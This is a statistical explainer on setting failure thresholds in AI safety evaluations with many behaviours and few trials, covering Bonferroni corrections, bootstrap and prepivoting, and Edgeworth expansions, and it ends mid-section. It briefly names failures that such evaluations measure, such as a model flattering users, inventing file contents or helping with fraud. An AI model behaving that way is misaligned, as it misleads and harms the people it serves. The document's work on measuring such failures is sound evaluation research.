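# Prepivoting and bootstrap-calibrated thresholds for AI safety evaluations with many behaviours and few trials

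## The problem of setting thresholds for many behaviours with few trials

A safety evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model behaves in ways its developer does not want, such as flattering a user or inventing the contents of a file. The evaluator runs the model through test scenarios, scores each output, and decides which failure rates are high enough to act on. This decision is routine statistics when there is one behaviour and thousands of outputs. But an evaluation may cover dozens or hundreds of behaviours, and there may be only a few dozen outputs per behaviour when each output needs a long simulated session or a human grader. Chance alone will then make some of the rates look high, and the usual formulas that allow for chance become unreliable.

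Prepivoting is a method for setting such cut-offs more accurately. The statistician Rudolf Beran proposed it in the late 1980s as a refinement of the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by resampling the existing data. Prepivoting adds a second layer of resampling to correct the error rate of the cut-off from the first. Edgeworth expansions, an older tool, give the size of the remaining error by adding correction terms to the bell curve. Statisticians have proved many results about both, but no published study seems to have applied prepivoting to AI evaluations. Claims about its value there are therefore inferences from the theory and from measurements on evaluation data.

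### The data and the two errors

The raw material is a table. Each column is a behaviour, meaning one kind of conduct under test, and there are d of them. Each row is a trial, meaning one scored output or transcript, and there are n for each behaviour. In the simplest case a cell holds 1 if the model failed and 0 if it did not. An invented example with d = 60 and n = 40 might look like this:

| | Sycophancy | Invented file contents | Help with fraud | … | Behaviour 60 |
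|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Trial 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Trial 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … | 0 |
| Failures in 40 | 4 | 1 | 2 | … | 0 |

In some evaluations, each row is a single transcript that a judge scores on every behaviour. In others, each behaviour has its own prompts, so trials in the same row are unrelated.

Each column has a true failure rate, p, which is the share of trials the model would fail if the number of trials were unlimited. The evaluator sees only the observed rate, p̂. The tolerance is the highest true failure rate that the evaluator accepts, and it is a policy choice. The threshold is the observed number or rate of failures at which the evaluator flags the behaviour. It must be higher than the tolerance, because a model whose true rate is exactly 5% will fail 2 trials in 40 on average but will fail 4 or more by chance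 about one time in seven.

Evaluators can raise a false alarm by flagging a behaviour whose true failure rate is within tolerance, or give a false pass by clearing one whose true failure rate exceeds tolerance. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but false passes more common. With a fixed number of trials, only a better use of the data can make both rarer. When there are many behaviours, evaluators usually try to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the behaviours tested.

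### Which way round to set the null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data are strong enough evidence against it. The test limits the probability of rejecting that claim when it is true, usually to 5%, but sets no similar limit on the probability of keeping it when it is false. So the choice of null hypothesis determines which kind of mistake the evaluator controls.

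Suppose the null hypothesis is that the behaviour is within tolerance. Rejecting it means flagging the behaviour, and the 5% level limits false alarms. A behaviour that isn't flagged has not been shown to be within tolerance. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), which runs 2,496 tests on language-model data, warns that failing to reject is insufficient evidence, "not evidence for the null". This matters when there are few trials, since a test can fail to flag a behaviour just because there is too little data.

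The null hypothesis can instead be that the behaviour's rate exceeds the tolerance. Rejecting it then clears the behaviour, and the 5% level limits the chance of a false pass. This test requires much more data. With a tolerance of 5%, a model whose true rate is just above it will still produce 40 clean trials with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so clearing a behaviour at the 5% level takes 59 clean trials rather than 40. If the evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of even one false pass among 60 behaviours, splitting the 5% evenly between them raises the requirement to 139 clean trials for each. If the evaluator only needs to claim that every behaviour is within tolerance, 59 clean trials for each are enough, because that claim can be wrongly accepted only if a behaviour beyond tolerance passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

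Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through this reversed problem for harmful outputs. At a harm rate of 1%, keeping the chance of false certification below 5% requires 299 prompts without a failure. Kaur also gives a formula for how far a clean result should shift the odds between "elevated risk" at some harm rate and "acceptable risk" at a lower one, such as half that rate. For rates of 5% and 2.5%, the formula implies that 40 clean trials multiply the odds of acceptable risk by about 2.8, which is weaker evidence than most people would guess.

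With a few dozen trials per behaviour, an evaluator can flag a behaviour as exceeding tolerance but can rarely show that one is within it, so the rest of this section takes "within tolerance" as the null hypothesis.

### P-values, the bootstrap, skewness and pivots

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If a behaviour's true failure rate is exactly at a 5% tolerance, the probability of 4 or more failures in 40 trials is 0.14, of 5 or more is 0.048, and of 8 or more is 0.0007. A test at the 5% level flags a behaviour when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so the threshold here is 5 failures.

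Those figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of failures in 40 independent pass/fail trials. Many evaluations have no such formula, for example because the scores are grades from 1 to 10 or because the statistic of interest is the worst result among many related behaviours. The most common substitute is the normal approximation. The central limit theorem guarantees that the average of n independent scores roughly follows a bell curve when n is large. The width of the curve is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of one score divided by the square root of n. The theorem gives little indication of how good the approximation is at n = 40.

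The bootstrap is the other substitute, and it needs no formula for the distribution. For the sycophancy column, with 4 failures in 40 trials, the evaluator draws 40 scores at random with replacement, so some trials appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator records the failure rate of this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used 10,000 such samples. The spread of the recorded failure rates is used to estimate the spread that the evaluator would see by rerunning the whole evaluation many times.

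Turning this into a test requires an adjustment, because the artificial samples come from data with a 10% failure rate rather than from a model at the 5% tolerance. The evaluator measures how far each resampled rate is from 10% and compares those deviations with the observed deviation from 5%. In the sycophancy column, the model had 2 more failures than expected at 5%. About 21% of resamples have at least 2 more failures than expected at 10%, so the bootstrap p-value is 0.21.

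The exact binomial p-value for 4 failures is 0.14. The gap arises because the spread of a failure count depends on the rate itself: at 10% the count has a standard deviation of 1.9, at 5% only 1.4. The bootstrap uses the spread at the observed rate, and the observed rate is partly luck. (In the extreme case of no failures at all, every resample is identical and the bootstrap spread is zero.)

Statisticians therefore prefer to bootstrap a pivot, a statistic whose distribution does not depend on unknown features of the data. If scores follow a bell curve exactly, Student's t statistic is a pivot:

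t = (p̂ − tolerance) / (estimated standard error)

When scores are normally distributed, dividing by the standard error cancels the unknown spread and leaves a statistic whose distribution depends only on n. For other kinds of score, the cancellation is incomplete. In a one-sided test, the main remaining error comes from skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, measured as the average cubed deviation from the mean in units of the standard deviation. A symmetrical distribution has zero skewness. A pass/fail score with a 5% failure rate has a skewness of about 4.1, because failures are rare and each lies far from the mean. Averaging over n trials divides the skewness by the square root of n, which leaves about 0.65 at n = 40. The normal approximation does not account for this skewness, and Edgeworth expansions add a term that does. Prepivoting addresses the same problem computationally,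 by passing the statistic through its own bootstrap distribution to bring it closer to a pivot.

### Sixty behaviours, forty trials

Testing many behaviours at the 5% level each is a reliable way to produce false alarms. The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests:

flag behaviour j if its p-value is at most α/d

Here α is the family-wise error rate that the evaluator will accept. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise rate is at most d × α/d = α. This holds whether or not the behaviours are independent, as long as the p-values are correct.

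If an evaluator tests 60 independent behaviours with 40 trials each, and every true failure rate is exactly at the tolerance of 5%, then every flag is a false alarm. The expected count is 2 failures per behaviour, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 1.38. The one-test normal threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, at 4.27, so the evaluator flags a behaviour at 5 failures. Bonferroni reduces the permitted error per behaviour to 0.05/60, or 0.00083. This moves the normal threshold to 3.14 standard deviations above the mean, at 6.33, so the evaluator flags at 7 failures. The exact binomial calculation at the same permitted error gives 8. The last column of the table shows the probability, under each threshold, of a false pass for a behaviour whose true failure rate is 20%, four times the tolerance.

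| Rule | Flags at | False alarm, per behaviour | Family-wise error rate | False pass at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, one test | 5 failures | 4.8% | 95% | 8% |
| Normal, Bonferroni | 7 failures | 0.34% | 18% | 29% |
| Exact binomial, Bonferroni | 8 failures | 0.07% | 4.2% | 44% |

Without correction, a false alarm somewhere is nearly certain, and the evaluator should expect about three. The middle row is more troubling, because the evaluator has followed textbook advice and still has a family-wise rate more than three times the target. The Bonferroni correction itself is sound, but it moves the threshold far into the tail, where the bell curve fits a skewed count worst. The normal approximation puts the chance of 7 or more failures at 0.00014, or 0.00055 with the customary half-unit adjustment for whole numbers, while the true figure is 0.0034. The approximation error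 hardly matters at the 5% level, but at the level that 60 behaviours require, it is a factor of six or more, and it grows as d grows.

The setting is a worst case in one respect, because most behaviours of a well-trained model will have true failure rates below the tolerance. If every true rate were 2%, the threshold of 5 failures would give a family-wise error rate of about 7%. An evaluator cannot assume the rates are that low, since the purpose of the evaluation is to learn about them.

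The normal thresholds also depend on computing the standard deviation at the tolerance, where the null hypothesis fixes it. Estimating it from each behaviour's own scores instead gives thresholds of 6 and 11. With a threshold of 11, there are almost no false alarms, but a behaviour that fails 20% of the time is missed with probability 84%. Both versions of the test are standard, and at 40 trials they err in opposite directions.

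The bootstrap is unnecessary for independent pass/fail trials because the exact binomial threshold can be computed. The example is useful because any approximate method can be checked against that threshold.

The same multiplicity problem arises when researchers compare language models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs without correction gave at least one false finding in 19% of 2,000 runs, compared with 4.2% under Bonferroni. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but the pairs share models, and positive correlation between tests usually makes their errors coincide. In the real data of *Revealing Side Effects*, which has 16 families of 156 tests each, 1,798 tests are significant before correction and 1,347 after Bonferroni.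 Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni that relaxes the limit step by step from the smallest p-value upwards, keeps 1,400.

The count d must include every behaviour tested, even those the evaluator leaves out of the write-up. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, follows this rule in its worked example. It ranks nine models and corrects for all 36 pairs, though only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking are of interest. When behaviours tend to fail together, dividing by the full d is stricter than necessary and causes more false passes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists overly conservative corrections among the common mistakes of small evaluations.

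### A laboratory's audit of sixty dimensions

Sixty is a realistic number of behaviours for an evaluation to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes an automated behavioural audit in which one AI model probes the model under study in simulated scenarios. Anthropic ran about 4,100 such sessions per model, drawing on a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenarios. A separate judge model then scored every transcript on what Anthropic calls "several dozen dimensions". The card lists 60 metrics, from cooperation with fraud and sycophancy to warmth and condescension. The judge scores nearly all dimensions on every transcript, so a conversation about personal finance also receives a score for harmful sexual content.

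Here d is 60 and n is about 4,100, far more than a few dozen. For each dimension, Anthropic plots the average score (out of 10) with a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true average in 95% of repetitions. The account of the audit mentions no correction for the number of dimensions and sets no tolerance or threshold for any of them. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

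If each of the 60 intervals covered its true value exactly 95% of the time, we would still expect about three to miss, however strongly the dimensions depend on one another. The chance of at least one miss would be about 95% if the dimensions were independent, but that figure is only a rough guide because the judge scores all the dimensions on the same transcripts. A reader who scans the charts for the dimension on which the new model looks worst is in effect applying an uncorrected threshold.

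Anthropic makes judgements of this kind in the text. It asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the alignment assessment, and the review identified an audit observation that the assessment had left out. Anthropic replied that it had omitted the observation because it was within noise. Without a stated threshold, an outsider cannot tell how large a difference Anthropic would have counted as more than noise, or whether it took account of the other 59 dimensions.

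Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well". Sample sizes also shrink when the evaluator asks a narrower question. Anthropic used about 720 scenarios to compare the models with and without their safety classifiers, and an outside group with a smaller budget, or a developer interested in one dimension in one kind of scenario, can easily end up with a few dozen. Anthropic has kept the format since. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists an automated behavioural audit among the contents of the November card.

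### Where the error bars came from

The habit of attaching intervals to such scores is recent, and much of the current discussion goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, proposed treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The average score is then an estimate with a standard error, and ordinary statistics applies. There were five recommendations:

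- compute standard errors from the central limit theorem, with a 95% interval of the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors;
- use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups;
- reduce random variation by sampling several answers per question, or by using the model's probabilities for the next token directly;
- compare two models through their differences on each question;
- calculate beforehand whether the evaluation is large enough to detect the effect of interest.

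Miller considered the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages and reserved it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. The largest of 60 failure rates is arguably such an estimator. None of the five recommendations concerns how many scores an evaluator tests at once.

Miller's advice has clearly been adopted, though it is hard to tell how much of this Miller caused and how much was existing practice that Miller codified. Anthropic published a plain-language summary of the recommendations. The UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework, Inspect, has built-in functions for ordinary and bootstrap standard errors, documented in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, but Miller had already credited Inspect in 2024 with computing the standard error correctly. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026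 on draft guidance. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors for benchmark scores, according to ExecutiveGov. Progress seems slower outside the larger organisations. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that error bars often lack a clear label. One of its examples is a label from Anthropic that mentions bootstrap sampling but doesn't specify whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval.

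Miller's formulas assume many questions, and the sharpest criticism of them has come from people who work with few. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pass/fail evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. The normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often at smaller sizes. They advise against the normal interval below a few hundred data points and recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian calculation. Arawjo's package, evalstats, prints no statistics below 15 items.

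Bowyer and colleagues found in the same tests that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Arawjo, after extensive simulations, warns against using them for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, which would include thresholds set by resampling 40 trials. But Bowyer and colleagues tested the simplest version of the bootstrap, which takes the interval directly from the resampled averages, without a pivot or a second layer of resampling to check the first.

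## How prepivoting works, step by step

A second layer of resampling helps because of a simple property of distribution functions. Let T be the statistic for one behaviour, such as the t statistic of its average score. Let F be the distribution function of T when the true average is exactly at the tolerance, so F(x) is the probability that T is at most x. Now put T into its own F. The result, F(T), exceeds 0.95 only when T is among the largest 5% of its possible values, which happens 5% of the time. It exceeds 0.99 in 1% of cases, and the same holds at every other level. F(T) therefore has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of F, which makes it an exact pivot. An evaluator who knew F could flag the behaviour whenever F(T) exceeded 1 − α and would raise false alarms at exactly the rate α. (This requires a statistic that varies continuously. A count of failures moves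 in jumps, so it has the property only roughly.)

Evaluators do not know F. Beran proposed using its bootstrap estimate instead and treating the transformed statistic as a new statistic. *Prepivoting to reduce level error of confidence sets* (1987) does this for confidence sets, and *Prepivoting Test Statistics* (1988) does it for tests. The first step is familiar, because one minus the transformed statistic is the ordinary bootstrap p-value. Anyone who flags behaviours with a bootstrap p-value below 0.05 is already assuming that the p-value is uniform. An estimate of F from 40 scores is imperfect, so the p-value is only approximately uniform. Beran's second step was to bootstrap the p-value itself to learn how far from uniform it is, and to move the threshold accordingly.

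Others resampled twice before Beran. According to Chang and Hall (2014), in *Double-bootstrap methods that use a single double-bootstrap simulation*, Efron used a double bootstrap in 1983 to estimate the error rate of classifiers, and in 1986 Hall applied the idea to the accuracy of confidence intervals. Beran's formulation covers both intervals and tests, and it can be repeated because the corrected p-value is itself a statistic that can be bootstrapped.

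### The algorithm

The steps below apply the test version of prepivoting to one behaviour with n scores. They follow the account of Beran's method in *Improving the Reliability of Bootstrap Tests with the Fast Double Bootstrap* (Davidson and MacKinnon, 2006).

1. Compute T, the observed average minus the tolerance, divided by the estimated standard error.
2. Draw B1 first-level samples, each consisting of n scores drawn with replacement from the original n. For sample j, compute Uⱼ, the sample's average minus the *observed* average, divided by the sample's own standard error.
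3. Compute the ordinary bootstrap p-value, q, which is the share of the Uⱼ that are at least as large as T.
4. From each first-level sample, draw B2 second-level samples of n scores, again with replacement. For each one, compute its average minus the average of the first-level sample it came from, divided by its own standard error.
5. Give each first-level sample a bootstrap p-value of its own, qⱼ, which is the share of its B2 second-level statistics that are at least as large as Uⱼ.
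6. Find the adjusted level α′, the value at or below which a share α of the qⱼ fall.
7. Flag the behaviour if q is at most α′. In terms of T, the threshold is now the 1 − α′ quantile of the Uⱼ instead of the 1 − α quantile.

Steps 4 to 6 use simulation to check the test in steps 1 to 3. An evaluator can't tell whether a flag on the real data is a false alarm, because the true average is unknown. But the first-level samples are drawn from the observed data, so the true average for them is the observed average, which the evaluator knows. Step 2 measures deviations from that average, so the null hypothesis is true for every first-level sample, and any flag on one is a false alarm. The share of first-level samples that the bootstrap test would flag therefore estimates the test's false-alarm rate.

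It is often easier to adjust the p-value and leave the level alone. The adjusted p-value is the share of first-level samples whose own p-value is at most the observed one:

q′ = (number of first-level samples with qⱼ ≤ q) / B1

Flagging when q′ ≤ α gives the same decision as step 7, apart from ties.

### A test that rejects 9% of the time

This table uses invented numbers for a bootstrap test that is supposed to raise false alarms 5% of the time but raises them 9% of the time. An evaluator would never see the last column.

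| Flag if the bootstrap p-value is at most | Share of first-level samples flagged | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.026 | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 0.030 | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.050 | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| 0.100 | 14.5% | 15.3% |

The evaluator reads down the middle column to the target of 5% and finds an adjusted level of 0.026. Using it lowers the true false-alarm rate from 9.0% to 5.4%. Before the adjustment, the evaluator would have flagged a behaviour with a bootstrap p-value of 0.030. Its adjusted p-value is 0.056, so the evaluator no longer flags it. The false-alarm rate is still slightly above 5% because the first-level samples come from the observed scores, and the test behaves a little differently on those than on the population they were drawn from.

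Davidson and MacKinnon explain intuitively why the correction should go in the right direction. Suppose resampling produces too few extreme values, so that the Uⱼ are less spread out than T. Then the ordinary p-value, q, is too small. Resampling from a resample should lose extreme values again, which makes the qⱼ too small as well. More of them then fall below q, which raises the adjusted p-value. If resampling produces too many extreme values, the same argument works in reverse. They add that the double bootstrap can't be expected to work perfectly, because the second layer may fail to mimic the first, just as the first may fail to mimic the real data.

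The sycophancy example, with 4 failures in 40 trials and a tolerance of 5%, needs a correction in the other direction. Its exact p-value is 0.14, but the simple bootstrap, which doesn't divide by a standard error, gave 0.21. The statistic is simple enough that we can work out the second layer from binomial probabilities, as if B1 and B2 were infinite. A first-level sample with 6 failures has a p-value of 0.24, and one with 7 has a p-value of 0.15, so only samples with 7 or more failures fall below 0.21 and count towards the adjusted p-value. About 10% of first-level samples have that many, so the adjusted p-value is 0.10. This is closer to 0.14 than 0.21 was, but on the other side. The correction could hardly be more accurate, because failures come in whole numbers and the only values available nearby are 0.10 and 0.21.

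### What the second layer costs

The double bootstrap computes one statistic for the real data, B1 for the first level and B1 × B2 for the second:

1 + B1 + B1·B2

With B1 = 499 and B2 = 99, prepivoting requires computing 49,901 statistics. Davidson and MacKinnon's example uses 999 and 399, which requires 399,601. A textbook recommendation of about 1,000 and 250 requires roughly 251,000. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* reduces the number of statistics needed by stopping the simulation once the answer is clear enough.

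B2 can be smaller than B1 because the individual qⱼ don't need to be accurate. With B2 = 99, a p-value near 0.05 has a simulation error of about 0.02, which would be unacceptable in a final result. But the evaluator uses only the share of the qⱼ below a cut-off, and upward and downward errors largely cancel across several hundred samples. Chang and Hall, following earlier work by Booth and Hall on confidence intervals, set B2 to 10√B1, which is 223 when B1 is 499. A minor benefit of using different values for B1 and B2 is that it can reduce exact ties between q and the qⱼ. Davidson and MacKinnon point out that such ties make the comparison in the adjusted p-value ambiguous. With B1 = 499 and B2 = 99, a tie is possible only at 0 and 1.

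B1 should be larger. With 499 first-level samples, the estimate of 8.4% in the table would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points from the simulation alone. Raising B1 to 4,999 reduces this to 0.4 points.

The double bootstrap adds little computation to an AI evaluation, because resampling reuses existing scores and makes no calls to the model or the judge. For 60 behaviours, with 499 and 99 resamples at the two levels, the computer calculates about 3 million averages of 40 numbers, along with their standard errors. This takes seconds on a laptop, far less time than producing the 2,400 scored outputs that the evaluation itself needs. These numbers of resamples seemed large to econometricians, who often have to refit a model for every statistic.

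The exception is a strict significance level, such as the 0.00083 that the Bonferroni correction requires for 60 behaviours. With B1 = 499, fewer than one first-level sample is expected below 0.00083, so the simulation provides almost no information about that level. With roughly 10,000 samples at each bootstrap level, about eight would be expected below it, but this requires about 100 million statistics per behaviour and 6 billion for all 60, which is feasible but takes hours. A common threshold for the largest of the 60 statistics avoids the problem because it needs only the 5% level, and a double wild bootstrap can calibrate it.

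### Two ways to do less resampling

Davidson and MacKinnon's fast double bootstrap draws a single second-level sample from each first-level sample. One second-level statistic is not enough to give a first-level sample its own p-value, so the method pools them:

1. Compute the ordinary bootstrap p-value, q.
2. Find the value that a share q of the second-level statistics exceed.
3. Report the share of first-level statistics that exceed this value.

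Suppose q is 0.03, the top 3% of second-level statistics start at 2.1, and 4.8% of first-level statistics are above 2.1. The corrected p-value is then 0.048. The method uses the difference between the two levels of resampling to estimate the difference between the first level and the real data. It requires computing 1 + 2B statistics, or 1,999 for B = 999.

Davidson and MacKinnon tried the method on a deliberately difficult case, a test for omitted variables in a model of yes/no outcomes. They used 40 to 200 observations and 100,000 simulated datasets per experiment. The standard large-sample test rejected far too often at every sample size. The ordinary bootstrap's rejection rate was close to 5%, and the fast double bootstrap's was closer in almost all cases, especially in the smallest samples. In separate experiments under ideal conditions, the fast version rejected slightly too often when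 B was small. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the rejection rate was 0.16 percentage points too high at B = 199 and 0.03 points too high at B = 999.

The shortcut requires the test statistic to be roughly independent of the distribution the resamples come from, which the full double bootstrap does not. This condition often holds when the bootstrap generates data from a fitted model, but it fails when an evaluator resamples skewed scores. A sample with more failures than usual has both a higher average and a larger spread, so the statistic and the resampling distribution change together.

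Chang and Hall proved that, for confidence intervals based on the t statistic with resampling from the data, the fast version's single second-level sample leaves the coverage error at the same order of magnitude as the ordinary bootstrap. The endpoints of its intervals are nearly identical to those of the ordinary bootstrap. (For correcting the bias of an estimate, one second-level sample works almost as well as many.) In their simulations with 20 observations from two skewed distributions, the exponential and the log-normal, the full double bootstrap had more accurate coverage than either the ordinary bootstrap or the fast version. The result also applies to thresholds, because a one-sided test corresponds to a one-sided interval. The fast version therefore offers little benefit for skewed evaluation scores, and evaluators seldom need the computation it saves.

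Lee and Young (2003), in *Prepivoting by weighted bootstrap iteration*, instead tried to gain more accuracy from each layer. The ordinary bootstrap gives every score the same chance of selection. Lee and Young change these chances as little as possible while making the weighted average of the scores equal the value under test. The resamples then come from a population in which the null hypothesis is true, rather than one centred on the observed average.

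In the sycophancy column, this means giving each of the 4 failures a 1.25% chance of selection per draw and each of the 36 passes a 2.64% chance, whereas the ordinary bootstrap gives each of the 40 results a 2.5% chance. The resamples then have an average failure rate of 5%. The number of failures in a resample follows the same binomial distribution as in the exact test, so the p-value is 0.14 without a second layer. The method can't do this for a column without failures, because any weighted average of 40 zeros is 0.

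In theory, each ordinary round of prepivoting reduces the error by a factor of order one over the square root of n, and Lee and Young proved that one weighted round reduces it as much as two ordinary rounds. But when they simulated confidence limits for measures of spread from small normal samples, they concluded that the theoretical gains were "not particularly apparent in typical practical settings". They still recommended the weighted version because its coverage was acceptable and its limits varied less from sample to sample. Confidence limits also require a search over many possible values of the parameter, with new weights for each. A threshold test avoids this search because it tests only one value, the tolerance.

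### Repairing a biased estimator

Beran designed prepivoting to improve a bootstrap test that was already right in large samples. *Bootstrap Inference in the Presence of Bias* (Cavaliere, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same procedure can also correct some tests that are wrong however large the sample.

The trouble arises with estimators that are biased on purpose. Suppose an evaluator steadies a noisy average by moving it a fifth of the way towards a fixed reference value, such as the previous model's score. The bias is then 0.2 × (reference − true average). The evaluator doesn't know the true average, so the bootstrap uses the observed average instead. The resulting error is about as large as the sampling noise and shrinks no faster as trials accumulate, so the bootstrap p-value never becomes uniform.

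Cavaliere and colleagues noticed that the distribution of the p-value can still be free of the unknown bias. Let B be the true bias of the statistic T and B̂ the bias that the bootstrap reproduces. The bootstrap p-value depends on the data through T − B̂, in which the unknown B cancels, leaving only the noise in T and the noise in B̂. If v is the standard deviation of T − B, which the resamples reproduce correctly, and w is that of T − B̂, then in the normal case a one-sided test with a nominal level α has a true false-alarm rate of

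1 − Φ(z × v/w)

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is its 1 − α quantile. In the shrinkage example, v/w is 0.8. A nominal 5% test then raises false alarms 9.4% of the time, with 40 trials or 40 million. Prepivoting finds the adjusted level, 2.0%, at which the true rate is 5%. The evaluator can get there by a double bootstrap or, when v/w is easy to estimate, by using the formula directly without a second layer.

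In a case this simple, the evaluator could have avoided the problem by testing the original average, and in large samples the repaired test makes the same decisions as a test of that average. The method is more useful where some bias is hard to avoid. One example in the paper is curve smoothing, where the bias depends on how sharply the true curve bends. An evaluator would face this kind of bias when estimating how the failure rate changes with conversation length by averaging over conversations of similar length.

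Prepivoting relies on the resamples having a bias similar to the real one. If a grader always errs in one direction, the resamples don't reproduce that bias. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly at the 5% tolerance, and a judge model catches every failure but also marks 3% of acceptable outputs as failures. The recorded failure rate is then 7.85% on average. With 40 trials and a threshold of 5 failures, the chance of a false alarm rises from 4.8% to 20%. Step 2 compares each first-level sample of the judge's scores with an average from the same judge, so the error cancels at that level and again at the next. Cavaliere and colleagues note in a remark that when the bootstrap's own bias is zero, the p-value depends on the true bias even in the limit, and its distribution is uniform only if the true bias is also zero.

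More trials make the problem worse, because they reduce the noise but not the judge's error. With 400 trials and a threshold set for 400, the same judge would cause a false alarm about three times in four. Prompts that are systematically harder than those in actual use have the same effect. An evaluator needs information beyond the scores to detect such errors, such as human labels for a random sample of the transcripts.

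## How Edgeworth expansions measure the error in a false-alarm rate

Running more trials shrinks the error from treating skewed scores as a bell curve, though it doesn't change a judge's bias. An Edgeworth expansion estimates the size of this error and how fast it shrinks by adding correction terms to the bell curve. The largest term depends on skewness and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials. The next combines the squared skewness with the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, and shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

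### The skewness term

Let S be the standardised mean: the average score minus the tolerance, divided by the true standard error. If the true average is exactly at the tolerance, the one-term expansion is

P(S ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) − γ(x² − 1)φ(x)/6

Here Φ(x) is the normal approximation, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x, and φ(x) is the height of the curve at x. The skewness of the average is γ = κ/√n, where κ is the skewness of a single score. The correction's factor x² − 1 is zero at x = 1 and grows quickly beyond it, so positive skewness puts more probability in the far upper tail than the bell curve does.

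Suppose the evaluator flags a behaviour when S exceeds z, the normal threshold for level α. The false-alarm rate is then about

α + γ(z² − 1)φ(z)/6

For every level up to about 15%, z is at least 1, so positive skewness causes too many false alarms at all conventional levels. *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (2021) makes this argument rigorous at finite sample sizes by bounding the expansion's error. If the effect of skewness is larger than that bound, the true false-alarm rate must exceed α.

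The formula also gives a better threshold. We want a value c = z + δ that S exceeds with probability α. For a small shift δ, Φ(z + δ) is about Φ(z) + δφ(z). Substituting this into the expansion and requiring the result to equal Φ(z), which is 1 − α, gives δ = γ(z² − 1)/6. The corrected threshold is therefore

c = z + γ(z² − 1)/6

This is the first term of the Cornish–Fisher expansion, which is an Edgeworth expansion solved for the threshold.

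In the example of 60 behaviours with 40 trials each, γ is 0.65 and the Bonferroni threshold is z = 3.14, so the correction is 0.65 × 8.9/6, or about 0.97. The threshold rises from 3.14 to 4.11 standard deviations above the mean, which is from 6.33 to 7.67 failures. The evaluator now flags at 8 failures instead of 7, in agreement with the exact binomial calculation. (The next term of the series lowers the threshold to 3.90, or 7.4 failures, which still means flagging at 8.)

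At the 5% level, z is 1.645 and the correction is 0.19. The threshold moves from 4.27 to 4.52 failures, so the evaluator flags at 5 failures either way. The correction grows with z², which is why the normal approximation was adequate for a single behaviour but poor after a Bonferroni correction for 60.

The expansion also estimates the false-alarm rate per behaviour when the threshold is left uncorrected. At z = 3.14 it gives 0.0036, while the true probability of 7 or more failures is 0.0034. That agreement is partly luck, because z = 3.14 corresponds to 6.33 failures and a count must be a whole number. The usual continuity correction for 7 or more failures uses 6.5 instead. There the expansion gives 0.0026, which is still much closer to the true probability than the bell curve's 0.00055.

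### Estimating the standard deviation reverses the error

All of this assumes that the null hypothesis fixes the standard deviation, as it does for pass/fail scores at a known tolerance. For graded scores the evaluator has to estimate it from the same data, and the statistic becomes Student's t. Its one-term expansion is

P(t ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x)/6

The sign has changed, so with positive skewness the upper tail now contains less probability than the bell curve predicts, and the normal threshold causes too few false alarms. A few very high scores raise both the average and the estimated standard deviation, and dividing one by the other pulls the largest values of t back towards zero. A sample with no high scores has a low average and a small estimated standard deviation, which pushes t far into the lower tail.

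This is why the normal Bonferroni threshold in the 60-behaviour example was too low (7 failures) when the standard deviation was fixed at the tolerance and too high (11) when it was estimated from each behaviour's own scores.

In a two-sided test, the skewness term cancels because the excess in one tail offsets the shortfall in the other. This is little help to an evaluator who flags a behaviour only for failing too often, because that test is one-sided.

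### The plain bootstrap corrects in the wrong direction

For a single behaviour at the usual levels, the simplest bootstrap, which doesn't divide by a standard error, does worse than the bell curve, even though its resamples inherit the skewness of the data.

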